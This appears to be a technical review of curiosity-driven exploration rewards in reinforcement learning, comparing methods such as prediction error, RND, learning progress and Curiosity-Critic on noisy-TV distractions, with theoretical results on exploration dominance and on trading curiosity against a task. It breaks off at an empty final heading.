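*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces the prediction-error reward to Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, from the same year, already contains a remedy for distraction by noise, which is to reward the agent when its predictions become more reliable. Schmidhuber built this as a system of four networks and tested it in an artificial environment with randomness, where it could do better than earlier systems that trained their models by random search.

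In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) describes babies and scientists as losing interest both in what they can predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort. He proposes robots that do the same. Schmidhuber (2010) calls irregular noise "unpredictable and boring". Much of the later work on noise tries to produce this behaviour in large neural networks, whose improvement is hard to measure.

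### Noise the agent can switch on

Hou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. With *state noise*, a TV is already on, and the agent sees static whenever it looks at it. With *action-triggered noise*, the agent carries a remote control, and static appears when it presses the button. The agent can get away from state noise by walking into another room, but it can produce action-triggered noise wherever it goes.

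ICM learns its features by inferring the agent's last action, so it should cope with state noise such as static on a wall, which doesn't help with the inference. The remote control gets past this filter, as a coin flip does. A changed picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder keeps the picture, and the agent earns a reward at every press.

In 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested whether noise distracts curious agents. The researchers had not noticed this problem in their games, so they created it in a nine-room 3D maze. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave the only extrinsic reward. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a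 TV and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning for agents using either inverse-dynamics features or features from an untrained random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

So a noisy TV doesn't always distract an agent permanently. The paper doesn't explain why the agents recovered, but they also had an extrinsic reward, so one that stumbled on the goal would have had something else to pursue. An agent driven only by curiosity wouldn't have that alternative. The researchers measured success at reaching the goal, so their results don't show how much of the lost time the agents spent changing channels.

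Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, later found a naturally occurring noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places. Gameplay videos from earlier work showed an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity repeatedly entering and leaving the maze, dropping dynamite as it went. The agent couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

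This agent trained on curiosity alone, but it still scored highly because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which earned points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how much of the maze the car crossed per episode and found that coverage fell sharply as the score rose, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

### Comparing a clean and a noisy copy

The experiments since 2018 suggest a test that a designer can run on any curiosity reward before relying on it:

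1. Choose an environment in which a program can count the distinct places the agent reaches. Hou and colleagues used a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states. For a car with continuous position and speed, they divided the range of both into 100 bins.
2. Make copies of it that differ only in their noise. In Hou and colleagues' maze, one copy had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and in one the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Where doing nothing is a useful move, as in Atari games, they added extra idle actions to carry the noise.
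3. Train the same agent in every copy with the same settings, several times from different random starting points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose their settings for one environment by adding up the new states visited with and without noise, and used fresh random seeds for the final results. Tuning each copy separately could hide the damage.
4. Train an agent with no curiosity reward in the same copies.
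5. Record coverage, and also the share of steps the agent spends on the noise.
6. Report the coverage in both copies and the drop between them, (clean − noisy)/clean.

Comparing curious agents with one that has no curiosity reward shows whether the reward helps at all. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) used a maze where the agent could call up a screen of white noise at any time and had to find a red box worth 1 point. A standard learning algorithm with no curiosity reward averaged about 0.85. Most curiosity rewards lowered the score, including random network distillation and disagreement between models, which in principle ignores noise. Only the paper's own addition to random network distillation did better, with 0.9. But the agent had little need of curiosity in this maze, and a harder one would better test whether the benefits outweigh the distraction.

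The drop on its own is misleading too, because if an agent explores badly in the clean copy, its exploration can't fall much further in the noisy one. The noise can also slow an agent down without attracting it. If pressing the button freezes everything for one step, even an agent that presses it at random will cover less ground. The drop for the agent without curiosity gives an estimate of this loss.

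### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method keeps prediction error as the reward but subtracts an estimate of how much of it is noise. The forward model has two outputs for each number in the next observation: a prediction ŝ′ and a variance σ², which says how far off that prediction is likely to be. The reward is the average, over all the numbers in the observation, of

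r_i = (s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The network learns both outputs by minimising

(s′ − ŝ′)²/(2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ²

Raising σ² shrinks the first term and increases the second, so it lowers their sum only where the errors are persistently large. With λ = 1, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. For the fair coin that average is 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward for another flip is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

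The weakness is that the network fits σ² to all its prediction errors, whether they come from noise or from ignorance. If the variance adjusts faster than the prediction, a room the agent could have learned about gives no reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the network will separate the two kinds of error cleanly. They add that the variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs the agent is meant to find.

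Their settings also made the subtraction larger than the formula suggests. In the games they used η = 2 with λ = 1. Once σ² matches the noise, the coin earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 per flip, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. In their grid world they used λ = 0.1, for which the best σ² is ten times the average squared error, and they clipped negative rewards to zero. Such an agent resists the TV partly because it undervalues anything noisy. A designer who copies these settings should expect the agent to neglect useful places that are noisy.

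The method worked as intended in the grid world, which had four or six rooms and an otherwise useless action that scrambled about half of the next observation. The noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by agents using plain prediction error but hardly affected agents using the subtraction. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the noise action replaced the game with random photographs. Without noise, inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation (RND) both did better than the new method, but the noise distracted both of them.

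RND's failure shows that the kind of noise matters. RND rewards unfamiliar observations, and the two faces of a coin soon become familiar. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that RND remains vulnerable when the noise source can produce many different observations. A reward could therefore pass a test with only a few TV channels but fail when there are thousands.

Other designs try to recognise noise by its effect on the predictor. Le and colleagues' addition, *surprise memory*, uses a second network that learns to reproduce the difference between prediction and observation. The reward is the error in the reproduction, so a surprise like many earlier ones, which is easy to reproduce, brings little reward. They argue that for white noise the second network can learn to copy its input, which also makes the error small. But if it learned to copy every input equally well, the reward for real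 discoveries would disappear too.

Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, reconstruct the features of the next observation from a compressed code and add artificial noise to that code. They expect noise that swings back and forth between steps to work better when there is a noisy TV, and noise that drifts slowly to work better when rewards are sparse and there is no TV. The designer therefore has to know in advance which situation the agent will face.

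### Rewarding improvement

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), Hou and colleagues' method, goes back to Schmidhuber's second idea. Its reward is the estimated fall in the forward model's error, on a logarithmic scale, since the last update:

r_i = g(o, a) − log MSE

where g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the earlier error, given the observation o and the action a, and MSE is the forward model's mean squared error now. If an update halves the error, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error fell from 8 to 4 or from 0.08 to 0.04. The error on static is about the same before and after, so its reward averages zero. The logarithm has a side effect. An agent can go on earning by refining predictions that are already nearly perfect, since each halving of a tiny error counts as much as the first.

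Hou and colleagues first tested the reward without an agent, using images of handwritten digits. A 0 is followed by the same image, which is easy to learn, and a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for the two cases stayed close together from the start, and both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then its rewards for the two cases differed enough to draw an agent towards the random digits. A third method, Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance (EDT), published in 2025, rewards observations that are far from anything earlier in the episode, and it gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout the test.

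In the three-room maze, LPM agents reached 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the noisy action, more than any other method. Without noise, EDT was best, with 1,276. Hou and colleagues give LPM's average over the three versions as 1,347.6, which is 7.6% above the next method. If this is a plain average, LPM reached about 1,269 states in the clean maze, fewer than in either noisy one. Random pixels seem unlikely to help an agent explore, so the results probably vary by a hundred states or so for other reasons. In that case, LPM's average lead of 95 states is weak evidence that it explores better.

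The clearest comparison uses MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The noisy version adds a second control. Whenever its value is above zero, the car freezes and random numbers replace the observation. The figures below are averages over five runs. EME, a method from 2024, also rewards distance from earlier states.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Drop |
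|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity went from nearly the best without noise to the worst with it, as expected from the argument about the remote control. LPM had by far the smallest drop, but without noise it came fifth out of seven. Going by this table, a robot that works in a quiet, predictable place would do better with disagreement or inverse-dynamics curiosity. Even with noise, LPM leads disagreement by only 6 points, and Hou and colleagues report a spread of 14.6 points around LPM's figure, so five runs are too few to tell which of the two is better. The table has no row for an agent without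 curiosity, so it doesn't show how much of each drop comes from time spent frozen.

LPM may do relatively worse in the clean version because it rewards improvement in the forward model. When the agent enters a new room, the model has not yet trained on that room, so there is no improvement to measure. Prediction error and disagreement can reward a new room immediately.

Hou and colleagues also tested agents on Atari games, measuring their scores. LPM came first in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, noise reduced LPM's score by 3.9%, while EME, the best method there without noise, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM agents began to score within 20 million steps, and RND agents needed 50 million. Given what happened in Bank Heist, a high score is weaker evidence of exploration than high coverage, but an agent can hardly score in Montezuma's Revenge without exploring.

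### What the information-gain theorem covers

The theorem that ties LPM's reward to information gain guarantees only a fraction of that gain. With Gaussian noise, the fraction is 2/n after n observations, so the guarantee gets weaker as the data grow. After 1,000 observations, the fraction is 1/500.

The reward in the theorem also differs from the one the program computes. In the theorem, the first term is an average over all the weight settings that seemed possible before the data arrived, and the second is the error of the setting that fits those data best, so the first minus the second can't be negative. The program starts with an estimate from recent errors and subtracts the error of a partly trained network on an observation it has not yet trained on. On a noisy TV, that difference is negative whenever a frame lies further than usual from the prediction.

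The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent from one observation to the next and equally strong everywhere. A maze with one noisy wall breaks the last assumption, and an action that replaces the view with a random photograph doesn't produce Gaussian noise. Hou and colleagues say it is difficult to analyse what happens without these assumptions, and they rely on their experiments for such cases. A designer should also rely on experiments there, and treat the theorem as a reason to try the method.

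### Learning the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, starts from what a designer would ideally reward: each update's improvement to the model on everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this directly would mean re-running the model on the whole history at every step. A rearrangement avoids that. Suppose the model's error on one cell of a maze is 5 when the agent visits it, and later updates reduce this to 3 and then to 2, where it stays. The improvements are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, the error at the visit minus the final error. If early and late improvements count equally, the same cancellation works for every visit, and the reward for a visit becomes

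r_i = error now − error at the end of training

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the *noise floor*, the average error that would remain however long training went on. They train a network called the *critic* to estimate it. After each step, the forward model trains on the new observation, and the program measures the model's error on that observation again. The critic learns to predict this post-training error from the agent's situation. The reward is the model's error before training on the observation minus the critic's estimate.

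Schmidhuber's two rewards of 1991 then differ only in how they estimate the noise floor. Prediction error sets the floor at zero, which is right if nothing in the world is random. One-step learning progress uses the error after a single update, which is a very noisy estimate. The critic instead averages over many visits and over similar places.

Curiosity-Critic and LPM both use a second network to predict errors, but they reward the agent at different times. The agent with a critic earns most when it first meets something it can't yet predict, as long as the critic doesn't expect the error to last. The LPM agent is rewarded afterwards, as the error falls. Bhaskara and Wang did not test the two methods against each other.

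The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The figures are the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. RND appears twice, once with the agent's position as input and once with the pixels.

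| Reward | Final error, learnable half | Late steps spent in that half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| RND on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| RND on pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, table of averages | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
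| True noise floor supplied | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Both versions of the critic beat every other practical method. The neural version also brought the error below 3 sooner, after 13,400 steps compared with 21,700 for RND on position. One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, which supports Hou and colleagues' decision to average over past errors. Random movement does well here, as Bhaskara and Wang point out, because the grid has no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell.

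The time agents spent among the noisy cells doesn't fully explain their errors, although Bhaskara and Wang blame it for the poor result for visit counts. The visit-count agents spent more of their time in the learnable half than the random agents did, both early and late in training, yet ended with more than twice the error. The critic with a table of averages spent only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half and came second among the practical methods. The order of visits may also have mattered, because the forward model trained on one observation at a time.

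If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent keeps going back, the critic trains on more errors from that cell, and the estimate rises. Bhaskara and Wang describe this loop as self-correcting. But an overestimate for a learnable cell can persist. The reward there is near zero, so the agent has little reason to return, and neither network gets the data needed to correct the estimate. In the experiment, the critic's estimates for learnable cells rose during the first 500 steps or so, while the forward model was still poor. They fell later, perhaps helped by the 30% of moves that were random.

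### Noise that is harder to recognise

In all these tests the noise is easy to pick out. It comes from a wall of random pixels, half of a grid, or a button with no other use, and a photograph of a ship looks nothing like a frame of Space Invaders. Curiosity-Critic has an even easier task, because its critic receives each cell's row and column, and the column alone determines whether the cell is noisy. Bhaskara and Wang name Atari and 3D games as the next step but have no results from them yet. Outside a test, the same action may produce both noise and information. A robot that opens a drawer sees the contents, which it can learn, along with shifting reflections that it can't predict. An agent that learns to avoid noisy actions would leave the drawer shut and never learn what is inside.

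The noise also stays the same throughout each run. A source that was random for the first hour and then followed a pattern would test whether an agent ever looks again at something it has learned to ignore.

Independent tests are scarce too. The comparison that favours a method usually comes from the paper that proposed it, and that paper's versions of older methods may not be the best ones. Aleatoric subtraction nearly matched plain prediction error on clean games in the paper that introduced it, but covered only a third of the clean MountainCar in Hou and colleagues' comparison. The difference may come from the environment or from less careful tuning.

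The most serious gap in these tests is that they leave out patterns that are learnable but slow to learn. Every environment described here combines patterns that a network learns fairly quickly with noise that it can never predict. Bhaskara and Wang's noise floor includes any error that the current model and training method can't remove, which they regard as an efficient use of a limited network. But the agent may then treat a difficult pattern as static. A designer can check for this with one more copy of the environment, in which the TV plays a long sequence that eventually repeats. If the agent ignores the sequence as readily as it ignores static, it has avoided the noisy TV by giving up on anything difficult to learn.

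## Working out what a perfect maximiser would do

Tests on trained agents rarely show whether a failure to explore comes from the reward or from the training. A theorist can leave training out by taking an environment small enough to analyse completely, working out which policy earns the most reward, and asking how much that policy finds out. Viteri and colleagues did this for about a dozen intrinsic rewards in an October 2026 preprint.

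### Comparing what two policies find out

Comparing the agents requires a standard that doesn't come from any of their rewards. Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if its history is enough to simulate what the other would have seen. An agent that has opened both doors in a corridor can describe what an agent that opened only the left one saw, but the second agent can't describe everything the first saw. The simulation may use random numbers, but the same procedure has to work in every possible world, with no information about which one is real beyond the history.

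In a given world, each policy produces each history of actions and observations with some probability. If u and v are two such sets of probabilities, the distance between them is

d(u, v) = ½ Σ |u(h) − v(h)|

where the sum runs over the histories h. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The error of a simulation is its distance from the real thing in whichever world it does worst, and the best simulation is the one that makes this error smallest.

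A policy explores at least as well as a rival if, by collecting enough data, it can bring its error on any fixed stretch of the rival's history arbitrarily close to zero. It *strictly dominates* the rival if the rival does not also explore at least as well as it does. Both policies start from the beginning, so an opportunity that the agent has thrown away counts against it. A reward is flawed by this standard if some policy that maximises it is strictly dominated.

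### One look or a lively display

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. If it *inspects*, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then stays off. If it *plays*, the display stays on and shows a digit after every button press, which depends on the button and a colour chosen at random. The agent already knows this rule. In both modes, display steps alternate with alarm steps, in which the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing.

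The agent starts with a probability of ½ that the alarm never rings, ¼ that it rings at the first alarm step, ⅛ at the second, and so on.

An agent that inspected can simulate one that played, because it has the same record of the alarm and can generate the display's output from the known rule and some coin flips. An agent that played can't reconstruct what the inspection would have shown. After a thousand silent alarm steps, the alarm may still ring at the next step or never, and the startup display would have distinguished these two worlds. Without it, the agent can do no better than guess, with an error of ½. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 however long it waits, so every policy that sometimes plays is strictly dominated.

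This standard is demanding because it is based on the worst world, and there is always a world where the alarm rings later than the agent has waited. The error of ½ remains only for that reason. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent with these starting beliefs assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to the alarm ever ringing. Averaged over the starting beliefs, the player's error shrinks to zero, and it loses time but eventually no information. Someone who trusts those beliefs may not mind the difference.

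### Surprise, counts and empowerment

An agent that maximises surprise always plays, for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the random colour gives the player 1 bit at every display step, while the blank display gives the inspector none. With γ = 0.9, the expected total of discounted surprise is about 8.0 bits for the player and 2.7 for the inspector. Raising γ doesn't make the agent inspect, because it gives more weight to the later colours.

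For pseudo-counts, Viteri and colleagues used a density model that tallies the four possible observations. The inspector sees at most two observations other than the blank or silent one, so its bonuses fade quickly. Over H steps it earns at most 2√H + 2, while the player can earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. For 1,000 steps, these bounds are about 65 and 85. Viteri and colleagues prove that every maximising policy plays if H is at least 64. Over unlimited time, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so neither figure distinguishes inspection from play.

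The third reward is empowerment, the agent's influence over its later observations. Take a sequence a of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and the observation o that follows the last of them. Empowerment is

E = max [H(o) − H(o | a)]

where H(o) is the entropy of the observation, H(o | a) is the entropy that remains once the actions are known, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing a at random. In an open cell of a maze, four moves lead to four different cells, so one-step empowerment is 2 bits. In a corridor where two of the moves run into walls, there are three outcomes, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At the bottom of a sealed pit it is 0. More generally, T moves with |A| options each give at most T × log₂ |A| bits, a limit that *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states for a version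 in which the actor can react along the way.

This definition uses randomly chosen actions only to score a state. As *Empowerment* (2013) points out, an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't choose its own actions from that distribution. On the alarm machine, the score is 1 bit when the hypothetical sequence ends at an active display, where the button determines the digit, and 0 when it ends at an alarm step or a blank display. A policy that inspects with probability s therefore averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step. The agent maximises both this average and the discounted total, for any γ below 1, by always playing. The undiscounted total is infinite for any policy that plays at all, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that nearly always inspects from one that never does.

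These failures don't depend on the worst-world standard. If the alarm were silent, a player would never learn whether it had gone off, so the information would be lost on average too, and all three rewards would still favour playing. Viteri and colleagues also give examples with only two possible worlds, where the loss is again permanent on average. In one, the agent can test a hidden bit or jump at random to one of two states, and it stays wherever it lands. A reward for spreading time evenly over states favours the random jump. In another, the agent can read the hidden bit or land at random in one of two uninformative states. Here the reward is the *maximum occupancy principle*, which favours unpredictability in both the agent's actions and their results. It is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time.

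### Information gain and the discount

The starting beliefs about the alarm contain 2 bits of uncertainty. The inspector removes 1 bit at startup, then on average 0.5 bits at the first alarm step, 0.25 at the second, and so on. The player removes nothing at startup, then about 0.81, 0.49 and 0.29 bits at the first three alarm steps. After any finite number of steps the inspector has removed more uncertainty, but both totals approach 2 bits.

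With a discount, earlier bits count for more, so an agent that maximises information gain inspects. At γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are about 1.68 bits for the inspector and 1.27 for the player, and at γ = 0.99 they are about 1.96 and 1.91. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, but inspecting remains the only optimal choice for every γ below 1. Without a discount, every policy eventually earns exactly 2 bits, so playing is as good as inspecting.

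The undiscounted total is the only version of information gain that fails here, although a designer might expect it to be the purest measure of how much an agent learns. It fails because the total is the same no matter when the agent finds something out. The failure is milder than with surprise, since inspection is still among the best policies and an agent might choose it by luck.

### Learning less in stages

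Information gain is one measure of how far beliefs move. Three others compare each possible world's probability before and after an observation. The *Brier* reward adds up the squared changes in these probabilities, the *Hellinger* reward adds up the squared changes in their square roots, and the *absolute* reward adds up the sizes of the changes. The last two come from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's 2013 work on knowledge-seeking agents. Both do better than information gain on the alarm machine, because an agent maximising either one inspects even without a discount.

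Viteri and colleagues then give an example where both fail. Four fair coin flips decide which of 16 worlds is real. The agent can choose to see all four results at once, or to see the first three one at a time and never see the fourth.

| Reward | All four at once | Three in stages, no discount | Three in stages, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2.71 bits |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
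| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 | 2.71 |

Each stage's result eliminates half the remaining worlds. Those worlds lose a total probability of ½ and the others gain ½, so the absolute reward is 1 per stage and 3 over the three stages. Seeing everything at once takes 1/16 from each of 15 worlds and adds 15/16 to the last, for a total of 1.88. A single change of belief can't earn more than 2 under the absolute reward, but the agent can earn it again at every stage. From the returns in the table, the stages earn more than seeing everything at once when γ is above about 0.56 under the absolute reward, and above about 0.85 under the Hellinger reward.

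Expected information gain doesn't have this problem when there is no discount. Each step's gain is the expected fall in uncertainty, so the gains add up to the expected fall from start to end, however many steps there are. The Brier reward works the same way with a different measure of uncertainty. A designer who invents another measure of belief change can test it on these 16 worlds before training anything.

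### A puzzle with the answer attached

Schmidhuber's compression progress faced a related objection much earlier. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Looks presents a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. A short program turns a hidden seed of n random bits into a sequence of 2n bits that looks random. An agent with limited computing power finds no pattern in the sequence and has to store all of it. Once the agent gets access to the seed, it needs to store only the seed and the program. If the seed is a million bits long, this saves about a million bits, and the agent receives a large reward for something Looks says most people would find very uninteresting. An agent that could set up such puzzles for itself could get as much reward as it liked.

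The objection depends on how the agent counts computing time. If it ignores time, it can try every seed until one reproduces the sequence, so being told the seed saves it nothing. If the penalty for time is logarithmic, the saving is only about log n, or 20 bits for the million-bit seed. But Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents that can't try every seed. Looks's remedy is to weight progress by the importance of the data, so that books and faces count but the output of a random-number program doesn't. This requires the designer to decide in advance what is worth learning.

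*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes an observation as most interesting when it allows shorter descriptions of the data the agent has already stored, or when the stored data make the observation itself much shorter to describe. Rayhawk's seed does this, so the more recent account doesn't remove the objection.

In the four-coin and seed examples, the agent's reward depends on how it acquires knowledge. It earns more if it spreads out the answers about the coins, or if it sees the puzzle before the solution in the seed example. Undiscounted information gain solves this problem, but it still values learning the seed as much as learning anything else. If the agent's hypotheses include every possible seed, finding the right one is worth n bits, the same as n bits about any other subject.

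Looks's second caveat, about people, is closer to the four-coin example. People tend to discount a reward t steps away by a factor of roughly 1/(1 + t), which makes them take immediate rewards at the expense of later ones. Looks suggests that they therefore prefer experiences that spread out compression progress, even when a rational agent could get more from another experience. The Hellinger and absolute rewards also favour learning that is spread out, but an agent that maximises them has consistent preferences.

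The problem with compression progress doesn't depend on limited computing power. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent with an ideal compressor and two buttons. One button reveals a hidden bit about the world and the other returns a coin flip. Whichever result comes first is then repeated forever. The resulting histories look alike, and the compressor isn't told which button is which. For any compressor fixed in advance, the buttons can be wired so that some policy earns the maximum reward by pressing the coin-flip button. This result is weaker than those for surprise, because other policies with the same reward may press the informative button. It also leaves open what happens when the compressor knows the wiring.

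### Where information gain can be trusted

Viteri and colleagues also prove a positive result for cases where there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. If one policy strictly dominates another, it earns a strictly higher undiscounted total of information gain, and also of Brier reward. An agent that maximises either total therefore can't have a strictly dominated policy. If some policy can simulate all others, every maximising policy can too.

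The proof works because a finite set of worlds has a least likely member. With four equally likely worlds, a simulation with an average error of 1% has an error of at most 4% in any one of them. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds whose probabilities shrink towards zero, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in a very unlikely world is large. Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite sets of worlds, but only under conditions that exclude cases like the alarm.

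The theorem is about the undiscounted total, but on the alarm machine information gain needs a discount. When the set of possible worlds is finite, discounting can favour the less informative action. Suppose one action reveals one bit immediately and nothing afterwards, while another reveals that bit and a second one, both after ten steps. The second action reveals more, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted value is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first. A designer who can list the possible worlds therefore has a reason to avoid discounting, while one who can't has a reason to discount at least slightly.

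A perfect maximiser may still have to leave something unexplored. If it can read only one of two hidden bits before the machine shuts down, no policy is strictly dominated, and the reward can only determine which bit the agent leaves unread.

### Scores that nobody can compute

Viteri and colleagues construct a new score for cases beyond the theorem. They list enough possible experiments to approximate any finite one, measure how badly a policy's history simulates each, and subtract a weighted sum of these errors from 1. For any set of worlds, a policy that strictly dominates another gets a higher score.

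No algorithm can compute this score for every policy. The proof uses two worlds that differ in one hidden bit, and an agent that can wait or reveal the bit at any step. For any computer program, there is a policy that runs the program a little further at each step, waits while it is running, and reveals the bit when it halts. If the program eventually halts, the policy explores as well as one that reveals the bit immediately, because the standard has no deadline. If the program never halts, the policy never reveals the bit. An algorithm that could score every policy could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

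The argument covers any score that never ranks a better explorer below a worse one and that ranks revealing the bit above waiting forever. Undiscounted information gain in these two worlds is one. With a discount, a bit revealed very late is worth almost nothing, so a program can closely approximate the value by looking a limited distance ahead. Viteri and colleagues add that an algorithm may still find a good policy in a restricted setting, and in this example revealing the bit at once is clearly best.

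Even where the calculation is possible, it may take too much computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the computation needed to plan an optimal policy for expected information gain grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. They also point out that information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure what an agent has already learned, but an agent choosing what to study has to predict how much it will learn.

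### Small worlds and short plans

Viteri and colleagues tested whether simulation error is useful as a practical objective by calculating three-step policies for 22 classes of four or eight worlds, with two actions and two observations. A deterministic three-step plan needs a first action, a second for each of the two possible observations, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes seven two-way choices, and so 128 plans. One objective minimised the average error in simulating all 128. The researchers then measured the largest error over all 32,768 four-step plans, which the objective hadn't used.

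The new objective had a lower error than the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 classes, tied in two and lost in two. But it lost in 15 classes to a policy that minimised the largest error instead of the average, while earning at least as much Brier reward. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy's history could simulate the other's exactly. A lower test score therefore reflected a different compromise and didn't mean that one policy had learned everything the other had.

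The ranking of the objectives changed again with more steps. Viteri and colleagues fixed six three-step policies in each class and counted the classes in which a new policy could simulate all six with an error of at most 2%. With four steps, this was possible in six classes under the Brier reward and four under the average-error objective. With five steps, it was possible in 10 classes under the Brier reward and 14 under the average-error objective. With random actions, it was possible in four.

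In an earlier benchmark with ten classes, a related objective tied with the Brier reward in five and lost in the other five, failing a test that Viteri and colleagues had set in advance. They designed the later comparisons after looking at the 22 classes, and they say that broad superiority has not been established. They disclose that AI assistants contributed throughout, including to the proofs and experiments. The mathematical results have machine-checked proofs, but Viteri and colleagues note that these can't show whether a formula matches the published reward it is meant to represent.

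*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tested six intrinsic rewards in larger simulations, mostly mazes of 100 states, on agents that plan with a model they learn as they go. Agents seeking surprise tended to stay in a room with random transitions, in line with the theory. Agents seeking empowerment explored poorly everywhere, but for a different reason than on the alarm machine, where even perfect knowledge wouldn't make the agent inspect the alarm. In the simulations, agents had to estimate their influence from their own model, which couldn't yet predict what their actions would do in unfamiliar places. So they judged their influence there to be small and stayed where they had already been. Perfect knowledge of the maze would remove this error.

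Across 135 further classes of maze, information gain was best on average for discovering all the states and for learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly. Gruaz and colleagues count even visits as a goal because the world may change after the agent has learned it, and an agent that stays in one region would miss anything valuable that appears elsewhere. The ranking of the rewards varied with the layout. Novelty was among the best for discovering states when they lay in a line with many one-way links back to a small room, because agents seeking information gain tried every action and kept ending up in the room. It was among the worst when the same number of states branched like a tree. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on every measure.

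## Balancing curiosity against a task

The agents in Viteri and colleagues' examples had no task to neglect. Suppose instead that an agent earns 1 point for each step it works on a task, and its discount factor is 0.99. Working forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. The agent also has a curiosity reward with weight β, but it can't earn both rewards in the same step.

If a noise source gives a bonus of 1 per step forever, watching it is worth 100β, where β is the weight on the bonus. Once β exceeds 1, the agent permanently abandons the task to watch the noise and learns nothing.

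Now suppose the bonus is for information, and the agent can read a store of 10 bits at one bit per step. Each bit earns the agent β, so it again leaves its work once β exceeds 1. It returns after ten steps, when it has read everything. The detour reduces its task reward by (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.6 points, however large β is.

Reading the store might also end the task for good, for example if the door locks behind the agent. In that case, the agent compares 9.6β points of curiosity with 100 points of work, and goes in only if β exceeds about 10.5.

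The threshold for the locking door depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 it is about 1.5, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 100. A short-sighted agent therefore gives up a lasting task for a small store of information much more readily than a far-sighted one. The threshold for the noise source is 1 for any discount factor. An agent with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information, so a bonus for information will make it miss only a limited amount of work, provided it can return to the task.

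### A fixed or fading weight

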